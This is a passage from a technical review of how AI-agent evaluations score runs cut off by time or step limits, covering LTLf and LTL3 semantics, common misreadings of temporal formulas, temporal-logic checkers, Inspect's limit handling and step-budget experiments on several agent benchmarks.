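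Hidden states alone are less of an obstacle. The method in *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) needs to observe only the labels in the formula, and it doesn't require knowing p_min or the number of states. It searches for a run that violates the requirement by deciding when to abandon the current run and restart. For settle, after the n-th restart, it runs the system in blocks of 2n steps. After each block, it checks the second half of the run so far and restarts if that half contains no fault. Otherwise it continues the run. If there is any chance that faults keep recurring forever, then with probability 1 the restarts eventually stop and the final run never settles.

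The evaluator never knows whether the latest restart was the last. At any time, the method can therefore only produce a run that looks like a violation. It also assumes fixed probabilities and finitely many states, so it could give wrong results if the environment changes.

Another approach is to replace the agent's full state with a few hand-picked facts. Wang and colleagues describe a household agent by facts such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and estimate a Markov chain from recorded runs. States defined this way do repeat. In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded moves from a state in which it was in the kitchen with the stove off. But the agent chooses its actions based on its whole history, so its prospects may be very different on two visits to the same simplified state, for example if it is on its first attempt at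 a repair in one and its tenth in the other.

A further problem with such a chain is that its verdict on an eventual obligation can depend entirely on how the evaluator treats transitions that never occurred in the data. Wang and colleagues normally add one imaginary observation to every transition that the rules of the domain allow. Suppose an agent stayed stuck in all 100 recorded moves from some state, but the rules allow it to move to a finished task. The imaginary observation gives that move a small positive probability, and if staying put is the only alternative, the chain predicts that the agent will eventually finish with probability 1. Without the imaginary observation, the same data give a probability of 0.

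Wang and colleagues built their system to warn of danger, and the simplification can work well for that purpose. In their driving tests, the system warned before every violation, although they used only 30 recorded runs per scenario, far too few for their formal guarantee. An early warning can be useful without being certain, but a definite "false" on an eventual obligation has to hold for every possible continuation.

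Evaluators can still rely on knowledge of the environment when judging language-model agents, because it doesn't require predicting the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agent behaviour, mentions verification systems that treat the language model as a component that may choose anything, so the evaluator has to model only the environment. If no sequence of actions could still complete the task, for example because the agent has deleted the only copy of a file it was supposed to repair, finish is false, whatever the agent would have done next. This holds even if the model of the environment is rough, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. However, this method can't identify agents that could still complete the task but never will.

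## How people and language-model judges read "eventually"

Every rule for judging a cut episode starts from a formula that one person writes and another may have to read. If the two people understand the formula differently, an evaluator can apply the rule correctly and still score the wrong requirement.

### Mistakes about endless traces

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand ordinary LTL, using three written surveys and then interviews over about two years. In the first survey, 90 students in a logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another. Greenman and colleagues turned the most revealing questions into a test, which they gave to 57 students the following year and then to 29 researchers who had met LTL before. In the interviews, 11 students took a similar test while reasoning aloud.

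The test had three tasks. Writing a formula for an English sentence was the hardest, with 47% of answers wrong in each student group and 28% among the researchers. For describing a formula in English, the error rates were 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. Participants did best at deciding whether a given trace satisfies a formula. Greenman and colleagues identified a misconception in 64 of the 513 answers to this task from the larger student group, 14 of 99 from the smaller one and 4 of 116 from the researchers.

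The most common mistake in judging traces was to think that p U q ("p until q") is satisfied if p holds forever, when the formula also requires q to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud and two of the researchers. For example, an agent might have to change only permitted settings until an upgrade is in place, written *permitted* U *done*. If the agent has changed only permitted settings by cut 7 but the upgrade is not yet in place, the trace fails under LTLf, though someone making this mistake would pass it.

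Another mistake affects the settle obligation. Four student answers treated F G *red* ("eventually always red") as false if the red light came on and went off again before staying on for good. By that reading, the web service violates settle at step 3, because it was healthy at step 1 and then failed. The formula allows any finite number of early faults. Some researchers made a similar assumption about "eventually" when writing formulas, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

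When writing formulas, participants most often mishandled "always", usually by leaving it out. This error appeared in 47 of the 285 formulas from the larger student group. Without its "always", the recover obligation is just ¬*ok* → F *ok*, which applies only to a fault at step 1. The web service is healthy at step 1, so it would pass no matter what happened later. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users of a teaching website answered 23% of 2,261 questions incorrectly, and that misplaced "always" was again the most common misconception.

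Sometimes students misread the question because its English was ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students wrote a formula that required it to be off first. The researchers classed such answers as reasonable readings of the question. A benchmark has the same ambiguity if it requires an agent to "get the upgrade installed" and the upgrade is already installed when the episode begins.

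Every trace in the 2022 study repeated its last state forever, so none of these mistakes concern what happens when a trace ends.

### Mistakes about the last step

Two years later, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the work to LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They gave a finite-trace survey to two classes at a UK university (22 students in 2023 and 18 in 2024) that had recently had lectures on LTL and LTLf, and to 24 people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. Novices in a US course on embedded systems took two surveys that covered only infinite traces, an introductory one before any lecture on LTL (31 students) and the 2022 test after a lecture (24 students).

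In the finite-trace survey, participants also had to explain why a trace fails a formula and decide whether an equation between formulas holds in LTLf. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Task | UK class, 2023 | UK class, 2024 | Symposium | Novices, before lecture | Novices, after lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a trace | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Describe a formula | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
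| Write a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| Explain a failure | 20% | 4% | 22% | – | – |
| Check an equation | 7% | 7% | 21% | – | – |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The symposium group had no preparatory lecture and initially only 15 minutes, so its higher error rates don't show that specialists know less than students. Still, a third of the formulas from this group, which included leading researchers, were wrong.

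Many of the mistakes were about where the trace ends. In the first three tasks, the three groups that took the finite-trace survey gave 191 wrong answers. In 32 of these, the participant misjudged how many steps a formula requires or allows, which was the most common mistake the researchers could identify. (The paper gives the total as 31, but its entries add up to 32.)

One test item asked participants to describe the LTLf formula *red* ∧ ¬X *blue*. Four answers were that the first state must be red and the second must not be blue. The correct answer is that the first state is red and, *if there is a second state*, it is not blue. X is the strong next, so X *blue* is false when there is no second state, and a trace with a single red state satisfies the formula. An evaluator who made this mistake would wrongly fail an episode for ending after a single red state.

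Seven answers contained a different mistake about G(*red* → X(¬*red* ∧ X *red*)). One participant described the formula as a light that goes off and comes back on, in a trace of at least three states. But the formula requires another red state two steps after every red state, so no finite trace with a red state can satisfy it. The patrol robot's requirement was impossible to meet for the same reason.

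The weak next caused the opposite problem. Nine students used only weak nexts in their formulas for a blue light that is on in the first state, off in the second, and then keeps alternating. These formulas accept a trace that stops after one blue state, although the description requires at least two states. In the slides for their talk, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) give the example G *red* ∧ N N ¬*red*, where N is the weak next. A trace of one or two red states satisfies this formula, but a trace of three or more states cannot. An evaluator who used it would fail every agent whenever the horizon was three steps or more.

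Inconsistent notation makes such mistakes more likely. Greenman and colleagues write the weak next as X with a subscript w, but *AgentLTL* (2026), a checker for tool-using agents, lists the same symbol as another name for its strong next.

Participants also had to write "Green is on in the final state" in ordinary LTL, if possible. This is impossible because an infinite trace has no final state. Six students wrote F G *green*, which is correct in LTLf but in LTL means that the light eventually stays on forever. So an author who writes F G *ok* may mean only that the service should be healthy when the episode ends. LTLf gives the same verdict for both meanings, so a benchmark that uses it would never reveal the misunderstanding.

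The survey included the equation G F a = F G a, which is true in LTLf and makes recover and settle the same requirement. The symposium group got 25 of 120 equation questions wrong, but the published totals don't separate this equation from the others. Some participants wrongly rejected F a = a ∨ X F a, which Greenman and colleagues interpret as a sign of a weak reading of "eventually". Under that reading, every unfinished episode would pass.

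These results show whether people know the rules of LTLf, which treats every trace as complete. The researchers did not ask anyone whether a trace cut off by a time limit should pass. Their questions and labelled answers are public in *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), so another team could fairly easily add questions about cut-off traces.

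### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks now have a language model read the record of an episode and decide whether the agent met the requirement. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested how well models do this on artificial traces. Each step was a sentence about a random event, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. Because the events were random, a judge could not use common sense to guess that one would follow another, as it could with an invoice and a payment.

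The simple requirement was that A happens and B happens at some later step. The complex one was a tree of such sequences with 16 paths, and following any one path was enough. Half the traces satisfied the requirement, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Alamdari and colleagues list seven models for their experiments, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

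They varied three things:

- **The gap between A and B**, from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple requirement, smaller models began to decline at a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex requirement, the strongest models declined too.
- **The number of requirements to judge at once**, from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as the number grew, for smaller models even on simple requirements and for the strongest models on complex ones.
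- **The number of objects described at each step.** The pattern was the same as for the gap.

These tests don't fully isolate each cause. The traces got longer as the gap grew, so their length may have caused part of the decline. In the complex version of the second test, the gap between events also changed with the number of requirements.

None of the conditions tested an unfinished trace. The judges had to answer VALID or INVALID, and Alamdari and colleagues treated every trace as complete, although the prompt did not say so. This choice determined half of the correct answers because, as with finish, no finite trace can refute "A, and later B". Their own monitor uses LTL3, which would have returned "not violated or satisfied yet" for every trace they counted as INVALID.

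They also tested whether clearer wording helps by presenting seven requirements in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. No version reliably improved accuracy across models and requirements. But at least one informal version, "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears," did not mean the same as its formula. The formula also requires the circle to appear eventually, which the English does not clearly say. A judge could therefore be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of "until", a word many students had misunderstood.

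In a separate experiment, models audited the action logs of AI agents in three simulated environments. A formal monitor with perfect information about each step supplied the correct answers. Models did worse when they judged the logs directly than when they only identified what happened at each step and the monitor applied the rules. Even a small model paired with the monitor beat the largest models working alone. The experiment is only weak evidence about obligations with no deadline, because its rules covered prohibitions, order (such as delivering package 2 before package 1) and short deadlines.

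### Writing down what happens at the cut

The studies show that readers may interpret a requirement differently from how its author intended, even when both are specialists. They don't show how often such differences have changed a published benchmark result. Most participants answered questions about coloured lights, without the software that could have caught some of their mistakes, and none of the studies traced an error through to a benchmark score.

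Preventing the problem is cheap, however. The author of a requirement can state in plain words what the evaluator should do when an episode is cut off. For the web service, the three obligations might read:

- **Finish:** "The upgrade must be in place at some point during the episode. If the time limit comes first, record the episode as unfinished, not as failed."
- **Recover:** "Every fault must end within five minutes. Do not count faults that begin in the last five minutes."
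- **Settle:** "The service must be healthy throughout the last ten minutes of the hour."

The last two add deadlines. Authors who don't want one can say that the episode leaves the question open.

If a requirement depends on what the last step means, that meaning should also be stated. Greenman and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who, whenever she wants ice cream, must eventually eat some before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, the short LTLf formula G(*wants* → F *eats*) is enough. But the formula doesn't include the deadline, so a reader who doesn't know why the trace ends there will miss it.

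Some evaluators already write part of this down. In a judge prompt from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), success at an intermediate step counts unless the agent later undoes it. This is stricter than F *done*, which is satisfied if *done* is true at any step, even if the agent later undoes it.

Plain wording may not be enough for a language-model judge, since more precise wording did not reliably help in Alamdari and colleagues' tests. However, none of their versions explained what to do at the end of the trace, so the tests don't show whether that explanation would help. Where possible, it is safer to have the model identify the events and a program apply the rule for episodes that are cut off early.

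People who write requirements can also check them against examples before using them. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds traces on which candidate formulas disagree. A person accepts or rejects each trace until at most one formula is left. Participants with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 decisions, depending on the number of candidates. A requirement's writer could do the same with cut episodes. For example, they could decide whether the web service should pass at cuts 7, 10 and 11, then choose a rule that gives those verdicts.

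## What temporal-logic checkers for AI agents do when a run ends

Tools that check AI agents against temporal-logic rules usually rely on LTLf, which treats the recorded trace as complete. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* uses LTLf to define a safe plan because "a plan is a finite sequence". That assumption suits a finished plan but not a run that stopped at its step budget. Often, only a tool's definitions and documentation explain how it scores such a run.

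### AgentLTL and the missing last call

AgentLTL checks the sequence of tool calls an agent makes, such as searches and file reads. One example rule in *AgentLTL* is G(*search* → F *cite*), meaning that a citation must eventually follow every search. On a finite trace, no search may come after the last citation. An agent that searches, cites, searches again and then runs out of budget has broken the rule, although one more citation would have satisfied it.

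AgentLTL can also check rules during a run and block a call that would break one, but only if a finite trace can permanently violate the rule. It can't do this for G(*search* → F *cite*) because a citation could always come next, so even a hundred uncited searches would trigger no warning. AgentLTL checks such rules at the end of the run, when the only possible results are "satisfied" and "violated". If the rule required a citation within three calls of the first search, the tool could check it as soon as those three calls had passed.

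The tool's built-in predicate Called(*cite*) is true if the agent cites anywhere in the trace, before or after the current step. Read literally, such a rule built from Called(*search*) and Called(*cite*) would pass a run that cites first and searches last. The intended rule needs a custom predicate that checks only the current call, which the language allows.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

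C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

In one published run, the agent fetches three numbers with tool_a, processes each with tool_b and adds up the results with tool_d. It makes all five calls in the right order and scores 1. The table applies the same rules to two invented variations. In one, the run reaches its horizon after four calls. In the other, the agent calls tool_d straight after tool_a, before it has any results to add up.

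| Rule | Weight | Stopped after four calls | Adds up too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call tool_a | 2 | met | met |
| Call tool_d | 2 | violated | met |
| Call tool_a before tool_d | 3 | violated | met |
| Call tool_b before tool_d | 4 | violated | violated |
| Make enough calls (two rules) | 6 | met | met |
| Score | 17 | 8/17 = 0.47 | 13/17 = 0.76 |

A "before" rule is false if either call is missing, so the one missing call breaks three rules and removes more than half the score. The agent that was one call from finishing scores well below the agent that made a mistake no later call can repair. But the four-call trace does not refute any rule, so LTL3 would return "inconclusive" for the three marked as violated, and an evaluator could report the score as somewhere between 0.47 and 1.

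### Budgets and forced stops

The AgentLTL benchmark gives an agent 10d + 10 tool calls at difficulty d, which is 20 calls at the easiest of five levels and 60 at the hardest. The longest correct solutions take about 45 calls at level 4, where the budget is 50, and up to 50 at level 5. A perfect run always fits within the budget, but an agent that repeats a few steps on a long task may not finish. Every call it still had to make then counts against it, as in the table.

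How often this happened is unknown, because the published results don't separate runs that used up the budget from runs the agent ended itself. The failures the benchmark revealed include both premature stopping and unproductive loops. A larger budget could help only with the loops, and perhaps not even with those. Before training, a small model averaged 64 calls on seven of the twelve task types, and the researchers describe it as cycling through tools without making progress. (That average exceeds the largest budget of 60, so this test must have used a different limit or a different way of counting calls.) After training, the same model averaged 10 calls on these tasks, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 50%.

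The evidence is better for runs that the checker itself ended. The researchers tested seven models with two kinds of enforcement. Under "block-and-warn", the checker blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, which can then try something else or insist by repeating the call. Under "soft-block", the checker ends the run after three violations of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average compliance score of 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 under block-and-warn and 0.53 under soft-block. Its accuracy was 56%, 79% and 33% respectively. The researchers attribute the poor soft-block results to forced termination, which leaves the agent no chance to recover. Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so the option to insist probably explains little of the difference.

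One rule type requires the agent to take the correct branch of a procedure and avoid the wrong one. An agent fails this check if it chooses the wrong branch, but also if it is stopped before reaching the branch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 65% of these checks without enforcement but only 21% under soft-block. Early stops can lower the pass rate, so this drop doesn't show that the agent chose the wrong branch more often.

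Stopping runs early did not hurt every model. Qwen3.5-397B had its highest compliance score, 0.94, under soft-block. The paper calls soft-block the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in its tables soft-block has the lowest compliance for three models and the lowest accuracy for five.

### What becomes of "open" at the last step

A checker can show which requirements are still undecided during a run. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) presents an algorithm that labels each part of a formula true, false or open at every step. The algorithm was designed for use in training agents, to show which parts of a long task an agent has completed and in what order.

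Their example is an agent that must collect two keys, F *keyA* ∧ F *keyB*. At the start, both halves and the whole formula are open. At step 2 the agent picks up key A, which makes the first half true and leaves the second half and the whole formula open. Giving a verdict on each part is more informative than giving one only on the whole formula, which would be "inconclusive" both before and after the agent picked up the key.

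When the episode ends, the algorithm replaces every remaining "open" label with the LTLf answer, a step called terminal evaluation. If the episode ends at step 2, F *keyB* becomes false, and so does the whole task. An unbroken "always" would become true. The algorithm takes the final time as given and makes the same replacement whether the agent has finished or a time limit has stopped it. For the web service, recover and settle would stay open throughout the run and then change to "fail" at cut 7 or "pass" at cut 10.

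An evaluator could avoid this loss by saving the labels just before terminal evaluation. The saved labels would show that the agent had one key and could still have found the other. "Open" is a slightly weaker label than LTL3's "inconclusive", though, because it may also mean that the answer is already settled and the algorithm has missed it. Brindise and colleagues point out that the algorithm can label a contradiction of the form "p and not p" open while p is undecided, although no continuation could make it true. They present the method with proofs and small examples and leave experiments to later work.

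### Passing because nothing happened

A rule about recovery can also pass because nothing ever went wrong. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studied these vacuous passes in agents trained by reinforcement learning. One example uses FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Some squares also have the labels *act* and *reset*, and the requirement is

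F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hole* ∧ G(*act* → F *reset*).

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses *act* and later *reset*, which satisfies the last clause. The other avoids *act*, so it satisfies the clause without a reset. Both routes pass and earn the same reward.

Bacchiani tells them apart with a strengthening test, which replaces *reset* with "false" and checks the trace again. Since F false can never hold, the last clause becomes G ¬*act*. The route that avoids *act* still passes, so *reset* played no part in its success. The route through *act* now fails, which shows that it needed *reset*. The vacuity score of an agent is then

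V = 1 − Pr(the trace needed the clause, given that it passed).

The score is 1 if none of the agent's successful episodes used the clause and 0 if all of them did. An agent that never succeeds has no score.

The same test works for the obligation to recover, G(¬*ok* → F *ok*). Replacing the second *ok* with "false" turns the formula into G *ok*, so a pass is vacuous exactly when there was no fault. Under LTLf, the web service passes at cuts 2 and 10, but only the pass at cut 2 is vacuous.

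In FrozenLake, Bacchiani's choice of reward affected how often agents avoided the clause. When agents were rewarded only for satisfying the formula by the end, vacuity was 0.24 higher on average than among agents with a similar pass rate and return (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.33). With an extra reward for progress towards satisfying the formula, it was 0.17 lower. The map allows a successful route that uses the clause, so the agents did not have to avoid it.

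Bacchiani's results were more uniform in Taxi, where an agent picks up and drops off a passenger. An added rule requires the agent to visit a maintenance point if it enters a state with a maintenance warning. In 22-step episodes, every trained agent avoided those states, so the perfect pass rate gave no evidence about whether any of them would have made the visit.

A natural way to find out whether a clause influenced an agent is to weaken the clause, retrain the agent and compare. Bacchiani checked whether this experiment would be valid for 173 published specifications, which contain 4,526 places where one could weaken a formula. Only 631 places (14%) passed. At 3,482 places, the weakened formula matched one produced by weakening a different place. Another check flagged 1,297 places, including some of those 3,482, as necessary for any success, as *goal* is in the FrozenLake formula.

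A place that passes the screen may still not give a useful experiment. If some agent can always satisfy the original formula, that agent is also optimal for the weakened one, so a difference between the two trained agents may be due to chance. These results concern how hard it is to trace a clause's influence on training, and they don't measure how many published passes are vacuous.

Vacuous passes also occur with language-model agents. One AgentLTL rule requires that every file or function named in an agent's final answer appear in something the agent has read. A refusal passes because it names no files or functions. When the researchers told the models to refuse if they lacked evidence, refusals made up 92% of the passes for Qwen3.5-397B (apparently out of only about 12) and 71% for Gemma-4-31B.

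### How the horizon affects vacuous passes

Shorter episodes leave less time for a fault to occur, so more of their passes on recovery are vacuous. They also leave less time to recover from any fault that does occur. These two effects can nearly cancel in the pass rate. For example, suppose a service is healthy at step 1, has a 5% chance of failing at the next step whenever it is healthy, and has a 25% chance of recovering at the next step whenever it is down. It recovers from every fault with probability 1, so it meets the obligation. Under LTLf, it passes an episode if it is healthy at the last step.

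| Horizon | Episodes that pass | Passes with no fault | Episodes with a fault that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87% | 93% | 68% |
| 20 steps | 83% | 45% | 27% |
| 60 steps | 83% | 6% | 18% |

The second-to-last column is a share of the passes, and the last is a share of the episodes with a fault. The pass rate hardly changes with episode length, but the kind of episode that passes does. At 5 steps, nearly all the passes come from episodes in which the service never had to recover, and when it had to, it usually ran out of time. At 60 steps, almost every pass includes a recovery. All the failures in the table are due to the cut, since this service would have recovered from every fault.

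An evaluator should therefore report both the pass rate and the number of episodes in which no fault occurred. Bacchiani also recommends adding test scenarios that force the triggering condition to occur. For a recovery test, that means injecting a fault early enough for the agent to repair it.

### What Inspect does with a sample that reaches a limit

Many agent evaluations use no temporal logic and let a general framework handle the end of a run. One widely used framework is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Evaluators can limit the time, messages, model calls, tokens or cost of each sample, which is Inspect's term for one attempt at one task. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, when a sample reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the agent has produced, "nearly always" as incorrect, rather than treating the limit as an error.

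This has the same effect as LTLf on the obligation to finish, provided the scorer inspects the state of the environment. An agent that had installed the upgrade but was still checking it would pass. The same agent would fail if the scorer looked for a submitted answer instead.

Whether a run is cut off also depends on the type of limit. A plain time limit counts time spent waiting for a busy model server, so heavy traffic can end a run that would otherwise have finished. Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which excludes most of this waiting. If one agent calls another as a tool and the second agent reaches a limit set on it, the first agent receives a message about the limit and the sample continues.

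Inspect treats crashes differently from time limits, though neither shows whether the agent would have succeeded if the run had continued. By default, the first error aborts the whole evaluation, as UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains. An evaluator can choose to tolerate some errors, but the failed samples are then not scored, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. A run that crashes a minute before its time limit is therefore left out of the accuracy figure unless the evaluator also turns on the scoring of partial work, while a run that reaches the limit is counted, usually as a failure.

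An evaluator can write a scorer that records "inconclusive". UK AISI describes an "unscored" result for cases where the scorer could not reach a verdict, and Inspect leaves these cases out of the accuracy calculation. But leaving out runs that were cut off can make an agent look much better. Suppose that out of ten runs, four succeed, two fail and four reach a limit. Accuracy is 40% if the cut-off runs count as incorrect and 67% if they are unscored. With more time, it could have been anything from 40% to 80%. The 67% is a good estimate only if the cut-off runs would have succeeded as often as the others.

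Repeated attempts can also hide the missing verdicts. By default, Inspect averages a task's scores across attempts before calculating accuracy, and ignores unscored attempts. A task with one success and one unscored attempt therefore counts as a full success, and the summary reports no unscored samples. An evaluator who marks cut-off runs as unscored should count them in the log, which keeps the individual attempts.

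Evaluators can also use the log to separate cut runs from finished ones later. UK AISI's *inspect ai.event* lists an event that records which type of limit stopped a sample, such as time, messages or tokens. With this event, an evaluator can publish the number of cut runs for each model, or rescore the runs under a different rule without rerunning the agents.

A limit works better if few capable agents reach it. UK AISI warns that evaluations with too small a budget underestimate what a model can do. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who write tests for Inspect, recommends first having a capable model attempt the task to see how many turns, tokens or seconds it needs. Testing one model may not be enough, however, because some models state a plan in one turn and carry it out in another, so they get less done within the same turn limit.

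## Experiments that vary the step budget of software agents

An evaluator can measure how much the step budget affects scores by testing the same agents at several budgets. One way is to run each agent once with a long budget and score the recorded run as it stood at earlier steps. The other is to run the agent again under each limit. The two methods can give different scores, mainly because an agent that knows its limit can plan for it.

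### Re-scoring a recorded run or running the agent again

A puzzle from *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of agents that make scientific discoveries, shows how large the difference can be. One of 32 samples is contaminated. The agent may test any group of samples together, and the result is positive if the group contains the contaminated one. At every turn the agent sees its limit of five tests and how many it has used. Five tests are just enough if each one halves the candidates, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

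An agent without a budget could test the samples one at a time, since it would also find the right one in the end. If an evaluator re-scored these runs as if they had ended after five tests, 5 in 32 (16%) would have found the sample. If the evaluator instead reran the agent and told it about the limit, it might halve the candidates with each test and succeed every time.

Re-scoring can also penalise an agent for not having answered yet. After three tests, an agent that halves the candidates with each test has four left and has submitted nothing, so it scores zero. If it had known it would get only three tests, it could have guessed and been right a quarter of the time. Re-scoring therefore measures what an agent has achieved by a given step while working towards a later limit, whereas rerunning the agent with a shorter limit measures what it can achieve within that limit.

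Re-scoring needs only one set of runs. The steps shared by any two limits are identical, so for an obligation to finish, the success rate cannot fall as the limit grows. Separate runs for each limit add chance differences, which can be large. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's success rate varied by more than five percentage points over ten runs with the same settings. But re-scoring can only test limits shorter than the original, because a run that stopped at step 20 contains no information about step 40.

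### SceneActBench: 10 to 150 steps

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the first design in *SceneActBench*. Their agents work in the 3D-modelling program Blender and try to match a scene shown in pictures or video frames. In one task the agent arranges furniture in a room, and in another it finds where the camera was when it took a picture. Each result gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its geometry matches the original. The study covers eleven configurations of ten commercial models. The official limits range from 30 to 80 steps by task, but for the budget analysis the researchers scored checkpoints at common limits from 10 to 150 steps.

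| Score | Change from 10 to 150 steps |
|---|---|
| Overall (average of five tasks) | +12.0 to +27.7 |
| Camera: find the camera's position | +15.7 to +79.2, average +51.3 |
| Articulated: make an object's parts open and close | −3.0 to +6.1 |
| Reconstruction: build the furniture from nothing | +2.7 to +8.8 |

The camera task gained most, probably because the agent can improve its answer through repeated correction. It renders the view from its current guess, compares it with the picture and adjusts, so every extra step allows another attempt. The average gain of 51.3 points on this one task adds about 10 points to the overall score.

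These gains suggest that the official limit of 30 steps stops many agents while they are still improving. At that limit, the eleven camera scores average 27 and the best is 34.5. The configuration that gained 79.2 points must have reached at least that score by step 150, more than twice the best official score. Likewise, the average at 150 steps must be at least 51. If the long runs resembled the official ones up to step 30, the average rose by at least 24 points after the official cutoff.

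The small change on the articulated task is harder to interpret, because an agent can score well there while doing almost nothing. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro moved only 13 of the 391 parts it should have moved, yet it scored 59.6, the fourth-best result. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would have moved the other parts later. The drop of up to three points is possible because the evaluator scores the scene as it stands at the cut, so a later edit can spoil a good result, just as one more faulty step can reverse the LTLf verdict on settle.

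The order of the configurations changed as the limit grew. The largest and smallest overall gains differ by 15.7 points, while the official ranking spans only 11.6 points, from 38.6 to 50.2. Some of these changes in order may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues ran each configuration once per case in the main study, and when they resampled the cases, the official leader came first only 64% of the time.

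Configurations that used more of their official step budget tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.68). This may be because weaker configurations need more steps. It isn't evidence that extra steps do harm, since every configuration's overall score rose between 10 and 150 steps. Two configurations with nearly equal scores can also depend on the limit to very different degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its steps and scored 48.9, while GPT 5.4 at medium effort used 33% and scored 48.7, so a tighter limit would probably hurt Claude Opus 4.6 much more.

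The same step limit can also allow different amounts of work in different setups. The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool, with the same step limits. Its overall score was 34.6, compared with 39.5 in the benchmark's standard setup, and the differences on the five main tasks ranged from −22.9 to +3.4 points. The two setups divide image reading, editing and rendering into steps differently, so an agent may get more done in 30 steps in one than in the other. They also use different system prompts, so the step count explains only part of the difference in scores.

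### WORLDBENCH: six models that keep their order

Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran their agents again at each step limit in *WORLDBENCH*. The benchmark has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. An agent succeeds if its work passes every check and it leaves all unrelated files unchanged. The table gives success rates in percent at five limits for the six models in the experiment. The last column gives the share of runs that reached the official limit of 30 steps.

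| Model | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Reached 30-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.6 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2 | 21.0 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 52% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 5.2 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 58% |

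The order is the same at every limit. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 steps adds between 5.6 and 13 points, but going from 30 to 50 adds at most 1.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro's slight fall between 40 and 50 steps amounts to one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The prompts number the agent's past steps but never mention a limit. The agents therefore could not plan for one, and re-scoring the 50-step runs at the lower limits would probably have given much the same table.

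The last column shows that reaching the step limit doesn't mean a run was close to success. GPT-4o reached the 30-step limit in 17% of its runs, but 20 more steps raised its success rate by only 0.9 points, or about one success for every 19 such runs. Across the six models, the extra steps added between 2 and 6 successes for every 100 runs that had reached the limit. According to Ranaldi and colleagues, the agents used these steps for repeated inspections and unproductive edits.

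The experiment does not show whether the order is also stable at the top of the full ranking, because it left out GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B. They scored 48.8% and 48.0% at 30 steps, close behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49.2%. GPT-5 reached the limit in 17% of its runs, as often as GPT-4o did. If it had also gained 0.9 points, it would have scored 49.7% at 50 steps, 0.2 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score at that limit. With a margin that small, either model could come first by chance.

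### CLASHarness: a twelve-point lead that disappears

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can sort out conflicting reports from other agents. For example, another agent may report that a software release succeeded while a dashboard shows that it is failing. The tested agent has to find out what is true, often from images, and in many tasks also repair the problem and hand over to others. The 600 tasks have reference solutions of 7 to 18 steps, about 10 on average. Agents are told their step limit, which is 20 by default.

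The researchers recorded why each run ended, so the bounds used earlier for *Incident-Arena* are easy to calculate. The upper bound counts every run that failed at the limit as a pass.

| Model (20-step limit) | Passed | Failed at the limit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 0.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.5% | 1.2% | 25.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.8% | 28.3% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
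| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 24.7% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 89.2% | 92.2% |

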